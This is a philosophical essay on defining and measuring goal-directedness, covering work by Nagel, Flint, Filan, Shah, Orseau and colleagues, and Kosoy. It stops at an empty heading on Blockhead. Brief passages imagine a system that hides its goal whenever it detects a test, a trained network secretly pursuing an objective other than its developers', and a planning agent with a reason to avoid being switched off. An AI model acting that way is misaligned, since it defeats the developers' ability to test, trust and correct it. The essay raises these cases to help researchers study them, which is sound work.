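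Nagel preferred to add a condition, adapted from Sommerhoff, that he called orthogonality. The laws of nature must leave the states of the parts independent of one another at any given moment. When a marble of mass m is a small distance x from the bottom of a round bowl of radius R, gravity pushes it back with a force of about mgx/R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The displacement determines the force, so the two are not independent. The governor on a steam engine does meet the condition. Its two weighted arms spin with the engine, fly outwards as the engine speeds up, and partly close the steam valve. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed while the arms sit at any angle.

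Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this requirement somewhat obscure, and whether a system meets it seems to depend on what we hold fixed. A shallower bowl would exert a weaker force on a marble at the same displacement, so if the bowl's shape is allowed to vary, the laws of nature don't tie force to displacement either. Nagel could reply that changing the bowl changes the system, but disconnecting the governor also changes the system.

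A simpler repair is to require negative feedback, as the 1943 definition did. This excludes the marble, which has nothing that works as a detector. Tugby thinks the requirement fits well with Nagel's condition, since a feedback mechanism is one way to connect parts that the laws of nature leave independent. But it makes the definition depend partly on a system's internal workings, and it makes the next counterexample harder to deal with.

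### The hawk and its missing master

The definition can also be too narrow. A trained hawk might fly out every morning to look for its master, who has died. The hawk is plainly searching for him, but its behaviour isn't plastic with respect to finding him, because it can't reach him by any route, and it can't receive feedback from a man who isn't there.

Animals and people quite often pursue things that aren't there. Okasha mentions a salmon heading for the stream where it was born after the stream has dried up, and scientists have searched for things that turned out not to exist. A homing missile that follows a decoy flare gets perfectly good feedback from the flare. If the missile's goal is whatever the feedback comes from, then its goal was the flare rather than the aircraft, and it succeeded. Lowell Nissen, a critic of these theories, complained that Braithwaite's account recognises only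 trial and success.

The natural repair is to stop requiring the system to reach its goal. Israel Scheffler pointed out in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963) that this creates a new difficulty. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. If the cat doesn't have to catch anything, we need some other reason to say that it is after a mouse and not a bird. Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who cried at night while his parents slept. The crying fits wanting milk, wanting to play or wanting a cuddle. This is a worse problem for Nagel than simply not knowing what the baby wanted. If having a goal consists in behaving in a certain way, and the behaviour fits several goals equally well, there is no further fact about which goal it was.

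Successful behaviour can fit several goals too. Larry Wright argued in 1973 that freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day in order to keep the light around them constant. In nature, this movement also has other effects. Wright mentioned the oxygen supply, and Okasha thinks avoiding predators is the more likely benefit. An experimenter can use a lamp so that following the light no longer has those other effects, then see whether the plankton still follow it. This is a good way to choose between candidate goals, and it depends on what the plankton would do in circumstances they don't normally meet.

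### Goals and dispositions

That suggests a counterfactual definition, which says what a system would do if things were different. The cat's crouching aims at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse that came out, changing course as the mouse dodged. Nagel sometimes put it this way. The definition also seems to cover the hawk, which would find its master if he were there.

Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, argues that definitions of this kind fail in the same ways as counterfactual definitions of dispositions. A disposition is a property such as fragility, which a glass can have even if it never breaks. The obvious analysis is that a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Philosophers raised a series of counterexamples to such analyses in the 1990s. Tugby found that critics of Nagel and Braithwaite had published very similar ones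 about goals more than a decade earlier.

C. B. Martin described a live wire attached to a machine, which he called an electro-fink, that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. The cat could be in a similar situation. Suppose its owner would bring out salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would then lose interest in the mouse. Until that happens, the cat is still after a mouse. Nissen had already imagined someone who wants to unlock a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock.

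David Lewis tried to repair the analysis of dispositions by adding that an object must keep the internal property responsible for the disposition while it is being tested. We could similarly require the cat to keep the relevant psychological state. That excludes the salmon, provided we can identify that state without calling it the cat's goal.

But a thing can also fail to do what it is disposed to do without changing inside. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, and boron rods prevent it without altering the uranium. Alexander Bird called things like these rods antidotes. Douglas Ehring wrote in 1984 about a bird of prey that tries to kill but regularly only wounds, and Tugby suggests that its prey might cast shadows that disorient it. The bird would still have the goal of killing, but it would never succeed in those surroundings.

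Mimickers cause trouble in the opposite direction. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but makes a noise when struck, which annoys someone nearby so much that he would tear the dish to pieces. The dish would break if struck, so it wrongly counts as fragile under the simple analysis. Scheffler had noticed that his cat, while crouching at a mousehole, would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so by the counterfactual definition the cat was after cream.

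Andrew Woodfield suggested, on Braithwaite's behalf, adding "provided that nothing interferes" to the definition. But nobody could list everything that might interfere. If we define interference as whatever prevents the outcome, the definition requires only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it, which is true of everything.

Tugby allows that somebody may yet find a formula that works. He thinks one of the more promising proposals is David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's, though it has critics too. They propose that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the right way in a suitable proportion of cases. A proportion seems much more useful than an exact condition for anyone who mainly wants to measure goal-directedness. A manufacturer can test how fragile glasses are by dropping a lot of them, without having to rule out odd cases like the person who hates styrofoam.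 Similarly, researchers can put an AI system in many situations and count how often it heads for some outcome. Odd interferences will matter little if the situations vary enough.

This doesn't solve every problem. A system that hid its goal whenever it detected a test would fail nearly all the tests for that goal, however many we ran. And the cat would go for cream in most situations where cream was available, so counting cases doesn't tell us what it was seeking at the mousehole.

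### Looking inside, or accepting goals as basic

Okasha concludes that attempts to define goal-directedness in terms of organisation and behaviour have arguably failed. No version excludes the marble, identifies a single goal and also allows for goals that are never reached. He grants that considering hypothetical behaviour may help, but thinks it is better to give up on behaviour and appeal to something inside the system.

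He also questions the examples themselves. Nagel and his contemporaries assumed they knew which processes were goal-directed, apart from a few hard cases, and tested their definitions against that list. But a tadpole becoming a frog, a salamander regrowing a leg and a salmon finding its stream work in quite different ways, and understanding one does not help us understand the others. Psychologists have found that, from an early age, people see purposes where there are none. Perhaps the items on the list have nothing in common except that they remind us of someone trying to do something. If so, refining the definition could not have uncovered a shared property, because the intuitions behind it reflected human psychology.

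Okasha thinks the best hope of avoiding this conclusion is that goal-directed systems have an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. This deals well with the hawk, which can represent its master whether or not he is alive, and with the cat, whose inner state might represent a mouse and not cream. Fred Adams had proposed something similar in 1979, treating the setting on a thermostat's dial as a representation of the target temperature. Tugby objects that a thermostat represents things only metaphorically. Okasha isn't sure the idea would cover growing embryos.

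It is also hard to tell from outside whether a system has such a representation. Portia spiders seem to survey the route before making long detours to their prey, losing sight of it on the way. According to experiments that Okasha cites, they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision, without planning.

Tugby instead gives a non-reductive account, on which goal-directedness is a power, a real property of a system that can't be reduced to patterns of behaviour or to counterfactuals. A power is by its nature directed at some result, even if the result never comes about, just as salt is soluble even while it is dry. The hawk's search is directed at its master in this sense. What the hawk would do if he appeared is evidence that it has a goal, but isn't what makes it have one. Tugby admits that impossible goals may still be a problem.

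Treating goals as basic properties removes the counterexamples, since none of them shows that goals aren't basic. But it doesn't help us find out what a particular system's goal is. We would still look at the same behaviour and run the same experiments, and the theory adds only the claim that there is an answer.

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) is a more practical attempt to keep part of Nagel's formula. It holds that a goal-directed action can go right or wrong. For example, it can come too early, be too weak, or happen when it shouldn't. It also holds that systems respond to markers of things rather than to the things themselves. Blood platelets, for instance, can't detect an injury. They react to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein to which an injury exposes them. This gives a sensible account of the missile and the flare. Heat is the missile's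 marker for an aircraft, and the flare has the same marker, so chasing it is a mistake. But calling it a mistake requires a standard. For blood clotting, Hill and colleagues can point to what the body needs to survive. A missile has no such needs, so the standard would apparently have to come from its designers, and Rosenblueth and Wiener had good reason not to rely on them.

### Flint's optimizing systems

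In 2020 Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, published an account of optimisation similar to Nagel's, though it comes from computer science. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed. Flint doesn't divide the system into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. When builders put up a house, the system includes them, the bricks and the site. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it back and still finish the house.

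He doesn't offer this as a definition of goal-directedness. He thinks that all goal-directed agents are optimizing systems, but not the other way round.

One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by minimising (x² − 2)², starting at x = 1. At each step it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from x. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates rise slowly towards 1.414. If someone interrupts the program and changes the estimate to 3, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimates fall back to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone overwrote a variable they were using.

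The basin for Flint's code is smaller than he says. He takes it to be every number that the computer can represent, but if someone changes the estimate to −1, the program heads for −1.414, which makes the expression equally small. If they change it to 0, the slope is zero and the program stops. If they change it to 100, the next estimate is about −3,900 and the one after that is over 200 million. The program is still an optimizing system, and Flint stresses elsewhere that every basin has an edge. But the example shows how easy it is to overestimate a system's robustness after trying a few disturbances, even when the program is only eight lines long.

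His other main example is a tree. If you cut off some branches, its final shape will be different, but it will still grow towards full size. No separate part of the tree does the optimising, whereas in a system where a robot moves a vase, the robot is clearly the optimiser. A tree is also fairly hard to redirect. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it take the vase somewhere else, but to give a tree leaves of another shape you would have to alter the genes in all of its cells.

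Flint uses an example much like the marble, a ball in a valley, and accepts it as a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot whose goal is to keep the ball at the bottom would make the system stronger, because the robot could lift the ball over a barrier. Flint's reply is therefore that optimization comes in degrees. *Defining optimization* lists such cases among the difficult ones, because people are mostly interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive. Flint can still distinguish the ball from the robot, since no tiny change would send the ball to a new destination. This test achieves part of what Nagel wanted from orthogonality, and is clearer. Ease of redirection can't measure goal-directedness, though, because people are presumably harder to redirect than a thermostat with a dial, yet more goal-directed.

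The hawk is more of a problem because, if its master is dead, the hawk and its surroundings will never reach a state in which it has found him, so they aren't an optimizing system with that target. A beginner who always loses at chess, together with the board and a strong opponent, isn't an optimizing system with winning as its target either. The hawk and the beginner both have goals, so Flint's claim that all goal-directed agents fall within his class can't be right unless he counts only those that succeed fairly often.

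The problem of multiple goals also returns. A tree that grows to full height also grows towards casting a large shadow, and the definition fits either target. Flint's robustness requirement rules out the trick of treating the exact outcome of any process as its target. If one billiard ball is nudged, the balls come to rest somewhere else, so their original final arrangement wasn't a target. But the requirement doesn't distinguish between two outcomes that a system reaches equally reliably.

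### Filan's bottle cap

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI researcher Daniel Filan worried that someone might train a neural network without realising that it had become an optimiser. Evan Hubinger and colleagues later developed this worry. To notice that a network has become an optimiser, one needs to know what counts as an optimiser.

Filan used a bottle cap to argue against definitions on which a system optimises for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system didn't exist or had its parts scrambled at random. More water would spill from a bottle if its cap were missing or scrambled, so the cap would count as optimising for keeping water in the bottle, which is absurd. Filan gives Abram Demski at least half the credit for the example, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* later used it as a reason to care about how a system works inside.

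Flint's definition correctly excludes an ordinary bottle cap. If someone takes the cap off, nothing puts it back, and while it is on, the water starts in the bottle rather than moving there from a wider range of states. But many travel mugs have a lid on a spring, which closes by itself after being pushed open. Like the marble, the lid and its spring therefore form an optimizing system, with a closed lid as the target.

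Filan later found counterexamples of the opposite kind, optimisers that a definition fails to count, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The name comes from Harry Frankfurt's cases against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. In the usual version, somebody kills of her own accord, but a hidden controller would have made her do it if she had hesitated. One can construct a similar case with two warehouse robots. The first stacks boxes while a spare stands by, ready to take over if the first disappears or breaks. The boxes end up equally well stacked either way, so by the definition Filan was criticising, the working robot isn't optimising for anything.

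This has the same structure as Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle, and Halpern's repair would help, because the first robot makes a difference again if the spare is held inactive. The repair wouldn't help with the bottle cap, which does make a difference. Flint avoids the question by treating both robots and the boxes as one system, but people who want to know whether a particular AI system has a goal can't do that. In a later review of his own post, Filan said it expresses a view that shapes his research, namely that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works.

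### What eighty years of revision achieved

Nobody has found the definition Nagel wanted, and Hill and colleagues quote a recent survey that still finds no consensus about what goal-directedness means in biology. Flint's definition, written nearly sixty years after Nagel's, has trouble with much the same examples. Restricting the discussion to examples that can be built wouldn't have made the problem easier, because marbles, salmon, decoys and bottle caps all exist.

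There has still been progress on how to investigate a system. The plankton example shows how to separate two goals that normally go together, by putting the system in a situation where it can't pursue both. The examples of the overcorrecting missile and the hawk show that failing to reach an outcome is weak evidence that a system wasn't aiming at it. These lessons would apply to a trained AI system even if researchers never agree on a definition.

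Some counterexamples also matter much more for AI risk than others. It does little harm if a definition counts a marble as very slightly goal-directed. Cases where the goal is missing matter more, since a system could do a lot of damage pursuing something it will never get. The cat example raises the most serious problem. A network that has behaved well throughout its training may have been pursuing its developers' objective or another one that happened to coincide with it, and its behaviour fits both until the two objectives require different actions.

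## The twitching robot and the utility function that fits any behaviour

In decision theory, a utility function can describe what Scheffler's cat was after. It would give a mouse a higher number than a bowl of cream if the cat was after the mouse, and a lower number if it was after the cream. This suggests defining a system as goal-directed if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. The hawk meets this definition because searching may be its best option given what it believes, even though its master is dead.

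The definition also seemed to have mathematics behind it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries, which are gambles that give each outcome a probability. They laid down four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
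- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a choice doesn't reverse the choice.

Writers on AI call an agent coherent if its preferences obey all four. Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. An agent that breaks them can lose money for nothing. In an example that Richard Ngo discusses, a traveller pays $50 each to go from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, and so spends $150 to end up in the same place.

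Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, argued that strong enough optimisation would remove any such failure that people could predict, so a very capable system should look to us like an expected utility maximiser. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah argued that it does not follow that intelligence by itself brings goals, along with the dangers of pursuing them.

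### One history out of 59,049

Shah's counterexample is a robot that only twitches. Suppose it runs for ten steps, and at each step it jerks left, jerks right or stays still, following a list stored in it at the factory. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible histories. If nothing else affects the robot, its list determines which one occurs.

One utility function assigns 1 to that history and 0 to each of the other 59,048. The robot gets 1, and no policy could get more, so the robot maximises this function and is goal-directed under the definition.

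Shah's own construction scores each step instead of the whole history. He sets U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The robot scores 10 out of 10, while a machine choosing actions at random would average 3⅓. This version also covers systems that react to their surroundings, because the policy can give a different action for every history.

The trick works for any of the 59,049 lists, and it doesn't depend on the robot. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, by Ronny Fernandez, extends it to every object in the universe by assigning a utility of 1 to the effects the object actually has and 0 to any others. Every object, including Dennett's lectern, therefore meets the definition.

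If the robot's motors are connected to a true random number generator, all 59,049 histories are equally likely, and the trick works only with a completely flat utility function. After the event we can still write down a function that favours whatever happened, but a policy that produces the favoured history once in 59,049 tries doesn't maximise expected utility. A random policy is optimal only if every history it might produce is equally good. Anyone who disallows flat functions can therefore exclude the random robot, but not the one with the list.

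Neither robot is dangerous, because each would just go on twitching if someone reached for its off switch. A machine that worked out how to twitch as much as possible could be dangerous, since it might guard its power supply, but it would be choosing its actions for their effects. The robot with the list only fits a description that someone wrote afterwards. Shah argued only against the claim that we can infer goals from intelligence. He treated whether people are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate question.

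The twitching robot would be easy to build, since it takes only a motor, a battery and a list of ten entries. A stored list that covered every turn of a conversation would be far harder to make. The only contrived part of the example is the utility function, which nobody has to build.

### Actions that begin with A

One can object that Shah's utility function only restates the robot's behaviour. This objection doesn't apply to his other example, an agent that picks actions beginning with the letter A. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah suggests that an agent is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve its goal, but he doesn't want the letter-A rule to count as a goal.

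The letter-A rule is short, and it does predict behaviour in new circumstances. It predicts that the agent will choose "advance" over "turn" and "wait", and "ask" over "buy" and "sell". But the agent's choices don't seem to depend on what the actions bring about. If somebody renames "advance" as "go", the agent stops choosing it, although the action's effects are unchanged.

Small changes to this agent affect how dangerous it is. If it only looks for an A-word among its present options, it has no reason to avoid being switched off, but if it plans to take as many A-actions as it can over its lifetime, it does, because it can't take any while it is off. A silly goal can be as dangerous as a sensible one when a system plans for it over a long period, so a definition that excludes all goals about the letter A may be too narrow for someone studying risk.

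### States and trajectories

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved something more substantial than this. Their theorem is about preferences at one moment between gambles that the agent may never face, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about what an agent visibly does over time. Applying the theorem to behaviour over time requires deciding what counts as an outcome. Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) considers two definitions of an outcome and finds that neither supports the argument.

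If an outcome is a world-trajectory, the entire course of the universe from beginning to end, then Shah's reason applies and no behaviour is incoherent. The traveller who pays $150 to go round in a circle may prefer trajectories that contain the trip. Katja Grace makes the same point in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where an airline boasts of having money-pumped its passenger and the passenger isn't worried. Grace still thinks, though, that coherence arguments push systems somewhat towards having goals.

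Suppose instead that an outcome is a world-state, a snapshot of the universe at one instant. Ngo then calls an agent coherent if it always takes the best action according to some fixed assignment of values that satisfies

V(s) = r(s) + maxₐ E[V(s′)]

Here r(s) is the value of state s in itself, s′ is the state that follows, and the last term is the expected value of the best course of action from s onwards. The agent's past matters only as information about which state it is in now.

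The traveller's choices do seem inconsistent. Let F, J and B be the values in dollars of ending up in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley. If each leg was worth its $50 fare, J was at least F + 50, B at least J + 50, and F at least B + 50. Adding these up gives 0 ≥ 150, which is impossible, so no values make the trip worthwhile for a traveller who could have stayed at home.

But Ngo points out that no theorem requires an agent to care only about states, and people often care about trajectories too. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment doesn't show whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from start to finish and wouldn't be content to play the last note with a false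 memory of having played the rest. Most people also care to some degree about keeping promises or acting honestly, so they care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

The traveller also didn't return to exactly the same state, since it is now slightly older and remembers San Jose. If its preferences can depend on these details, San Francisco before the trip and San Francisco after the trip are different outcomes, and the contradiction disappears. We normally ignore such details. When somebody refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we say that she changed her mind, not that she prefers having an ice cream and a memory of refusing one. But the theorem doesn't specify which details matter, so this is our own judgement.

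Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident in his two definitions but stood by the overall argument. The objection about details still holds, because it applies to any definition that relies on the agent facing the same outcome twice.

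### Restricting the utility functions

The simplest repair is to admit fewer utility functions. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows that this can work in a small deterministic world where only the final state has any value. Some policies in that world are optimal only for a utility function that values every final state equally, and these are exactly the policies that reveal inconsistent preferences.

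For example, suppose the twitching robot is on a long track, each jerk moves it one place, and its ten moves take it two places to the right overall. From position 0, it ends at 2. It could have reached 3, so if it is maximising something, 2 must be worth at least as much as 3. From position 1, the same moves take it to 3. It could have reached 2, so 3 must be worth at least as much as 2. The two positions are therefore equally good. The same argument from other starting positions shows that every place on the track is equally good, so the utility function must be flat. We have already disallowed flat functions, so the robot has no goal.

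A robot whose list is "left" ten times passes, because those moves fit the goal of being as far left as possible. This result is fairly reasonable, but it means a stuck motor can produce the same behaviour as a simple goal.

The proof needs the robot's behaviour from several starting points. A single run from position 0 would not rule out that the robot wanted to be at 2, because one run always fits the goal of reaching some final state. The plankton example showed the same problem.

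Ngo's examples expose two weaknesses in the repair. It excludes the author and the musician, because no final state can express their goals. It also depends on what we include in a state. If the robot keeps a log of its movements, its ten jerks can end in 59,049 different final states instead of 21 positions, and we can restate Shah's function as a preference for one particular log. We could leave the log out of the state, but then we would need a reason to leave it out and keep the position.

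### Requiring the goal to be simpler than the behaviour

Fernandez accepted Shah's observation that every system can be described as a maximiser, but argued that this description is only sometimes useful, and that when it is, the system will seem goal-directed to whoever finds it useful. This is Dennett's comparative test with utility functions in place of beliefs and desires. *bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* likewise holds that expected utility theory predicts almost nothing unless combined with some notion of complexity.

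Each of the twitching robot's choices among three actions takes about 1.58 bits to record, so a list of ten takes about 16. Shah's utility function has to include the same list plus the instruction to maximise, so it is slightly longer than the list alone. For a good chess program, the goal-based description is far shorter, because the rules of chess and the aim of winning fit on a page, while a list of the program's replies to every position would not fit in any library.

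The test must compare the goal with the behaviour, because requiring only simple behaviour would admit a machine that always takes the same action, and requiring only a simple goal would admit the letter A. There is more than one way to measure the difference. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the subject of *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), avoids some of the trouble by measuring a system against a stated utility function. Two earlier proposals let the utility function vary and penalise its complexity.

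### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) treated the question as a problem of statistical inference. An observer sees a system receive a series of inputs x and produce a series of outputs y, and considers two families of hypotheses.

A device is a rule that gives a probability for each output directly from what has happened so far. An agent is a utility function together with a policy that mostly takes the best action for it, and takes some other action with probability ε. Each family gets a prior probability of one half. Within a family, the observer averages the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the observed outputs, using prior weights w:

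M_device = Σ w_d · P(y | x, d)

M_agent = Σ w_u · P(y | x, u)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | x, y) = M_agent / (M_device + M_agent)

The general theory favours simpler devices by giving them more weight. A device whose shortest program is ℓ bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight and ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. One can weight utility functions in the same way.

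Orseau and colleagues used Dennett's examples to show how the definition should classify systems. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without looking ahead, counts as an agent because its goal of winning at Go is simple to state, while its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. The definition is thus purely behavioural, so a system that does no planning can satisfy it.

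The test used a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right. Described as a device, the triangle responds only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four possible last moves and six kinds of cell, a device needs 24 rules, and there are 4²⁴ (more than a hundred trillion) ways to choose them. Described as an agent, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons. The experiment used flat priors instead of program lengths, but a flexible family of descriptions is still penalised, because it has to spread its probability over all the behaviours it could have explained.

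Suppose the triangle goes round a loop of four moves six times. Under their formulas, the device family needs four rules, each used six times without exception, and gives each rule a probability of 1/84. The combined probability is about 1 in 50 million, far higher than the 1 in 280 trillion for 24 random moves. Now suppose the triangle makes 24 moves along the only shortest path to a balloon. The agent family gives this a probability of at least 1/100, the product of 1/4 for picking the right balloon and 1/25 for not knowing ε in advance.

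The numbers below are the negative natural logarithms of the probability each family assigned to the path, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| Path | Device | Agent | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
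| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The odds are hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device for the circles, and about 940 to one in favour of an agent for the direct walk to the magenta balloon. The 66-step walk is the most encouraging result because the method detected a goal in a system that pursued it badly, a case that definitions based on success have trouble with.

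Other rows show how much the result depends on the observer's starting hypotheses. The triangle that switched balloons was classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals on the way. With fixed goals, the agent score was 92.14, and the device hypothesis fit much better. They acknowledged that one might say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but argued that a simple reactive rule explains it better. However, the experiment never compared these two explanations, because avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals.

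The random path is the closest thing here to the twitching robot, and the method gives it a probability of 0.92 of being a device. Yet a fair four-sided die would have scored 138.6, better than either family. The posterior only compares the two explanations, so it can strongly favour one even when both are poor. It also doesn't measure how goal-directed the triangle is. If the triangle keeps walking efficiently from balloon to balloon, the probability of "agent" approaches 1 because evidence accumulates, even though the triangle is no more goal-directed than before.

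Mistakes also make it hard to infer a goal from behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if we don't know how rational an agent is, we can't infer what it wants by choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour. A player who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Simplicity doesn't favour either explanation, because "maximise" is no simpler an instruction than "minimise". The grid world has a small version of this problem, because Orseau and colleagues allow ε to take any value up to 1. At 1 the agent never takes the best action, so a triangle that always fled from the magenta balloon would fit the hypothesis that it wants the balloon and almost always errs.

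### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure of degree. Her definition asks how much harder it is to describe a policy that does well than to describe what it does well at. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some beliefs ζ and some utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, as judged by ζ and U, satisfies

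K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. K(π′) is that length for the rival policy, and K(U) is that length for the goal. The beliefs ζ are a prior, a probability for each way the environment might respond, and ζ₀ is a neutral prior that gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far ζ departs from ζ₀. Subtracting K(U) and D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) from K(π′) leaves g. If g is 500, any program that matches the policy must be at least 500 bits longer than the goal and the beliefs together.

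To see what happens to the twitching robot, give it a longer list of 10,000 twitches, which the factory chose by rolling dice. The list takes about 15,850 bits. Shah's utility function has to contain the list, so K(U) is about 15,850 as well. The robot's own policy is among those that do at least as well as the robot, so it has to satisfy the inequality:

15,850 ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + 15,850 + g

D is never negative, so g can't be more than a few bits above zero. A simpler goal doesn't help. If we say the robot wants to twitch left as often as possible, the policy "always twitch left" does better and takes only a few bits to describe. The letter-A agent also scores near zero as long as its A-words are easy to find, because its goal and its policy are equally short.

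A high score requires a goal that is easy to state and hard to achieve. The score is infinite for a policy that no program can match, so nobody could build a policy with that score. Kosoy calls such a policy perfectly goal-directed.

If a policy's complexity is measured only by program length, a chess champion gets little credit for playing well, because a short program that searches every line of play to the end would match any champion if it ever finished. Kosoy's original version of the definition gives the champion credit for playing well without that search, because it also counts running time, memory and the work done beforehand as complexity. It uses the logarithms of the times, so a brute-force search through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much complexity as storing n bits.

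The term for beliefs is meant to block another trick, which is to credit the robot with an ordinary goal instead of a strange one, but with the strange belief that any departure from its list leads to disaster. Kosoy held that her definition prevents anyone from hiding the policy in the prior like this, but as written it doesn't seem to. A prior that gives half its weight to ζ₀ and half to the world where departures are disastrous diverges from ζ₀ by at most one bit, however long the list is. Yet under this prior a policy has to follow the list closely to do as well as the robot, so the robot could get a high score for a simple goal. Using the length of the shortest description of ζ instead of the divergence would probably fix this, since that description would have to include the list.

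### The choice of description language

Both proposals depend on the length of descriptions, which depends on the language. Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, which also describes his procedure for revising rules. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. That sounds more complicated than "green", but in a language with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words, "green" needs the longer definition.

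The standard reply is that the choice of language can lengthen a description by at most a constant, the length of a translator that lets programs written in one language run in another. Kosoy considered this an advantage over Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, where a perverse choice of language can make the ideal agent repeat one action for ever.

But the constant can be large compared with the descriptions of the systems we want to classify. The twitching robot scored near zero because it takes only a few bits to turn "value this list" into "follow this list". In a language where that step took 5,000 bits, the robot could score nearly 5,000. A thermostat's two descriptions differ so little in length that almost any change of language could change how it is classified. The classification of a large trained network is much less sensitive to the choice of language, because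 no language that anyone would use makes millions of weights shorter to describe than the rules of Go.

In the general version of *Agents and Devices*, any agent can be rewritten as a device that contains a planner by adding enough code. Shah's trick turns any device into an agent that values doing what the device does. If neither translation takes more than c bits, the odds between the two families stay between 2^c to one and one to 2^c, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggested a prior that also counts computing time, since a device that contains a planner is slow. They saw that this could make everything look like an agent, because the prior would not count the time agents spend planning. To correct for this, they suggested increasing the penalty on utility functions, for instance by counting each bit twice. That may be sensible, but the theory doesn't determine the factor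 of two.

Anyone who applies these measures therefore has to choose a language or a list of candidate goals before looking at the system. Otherwise they could pick one afterwards that gives the answer they wanted. Even then, ruling out a high score on Kosoy's measure is much easier than establishing one. A short program that does as well as the system for a proposed goal and prior proves that this pair can't support a high score. But even a long search that fails to find such a program doesn't prove that none exists, because no general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity.

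## Blockhead, a lookup table that converses

Kosoy's measure and the method of Orseau and colleagues both classify a system by its policy, so two machines that respond identically in every situation get the same result. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that philosophers now call Blockhead. He meant it to show that a machine could respond exactly as an intelligent being would without being intelligent.

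Blockhead's task is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, say an hour, and tries to tell which is which. A typist could produce only a finite number of different series of sentences in an hour, because the words and the time are both limited. Programmers list every series and keep each one that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To sound convincing, they write as one particular person, and Block suggested his Aunt Bertha.

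When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. In a version that needs less storage, the programmers store a branching tree with a single reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. Block suggested that the programmers could handle questions about this morning's news by having the machine imitate someone like Robinson Crusoe, who has heard no news for years.

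### What Block concluded about intelligence

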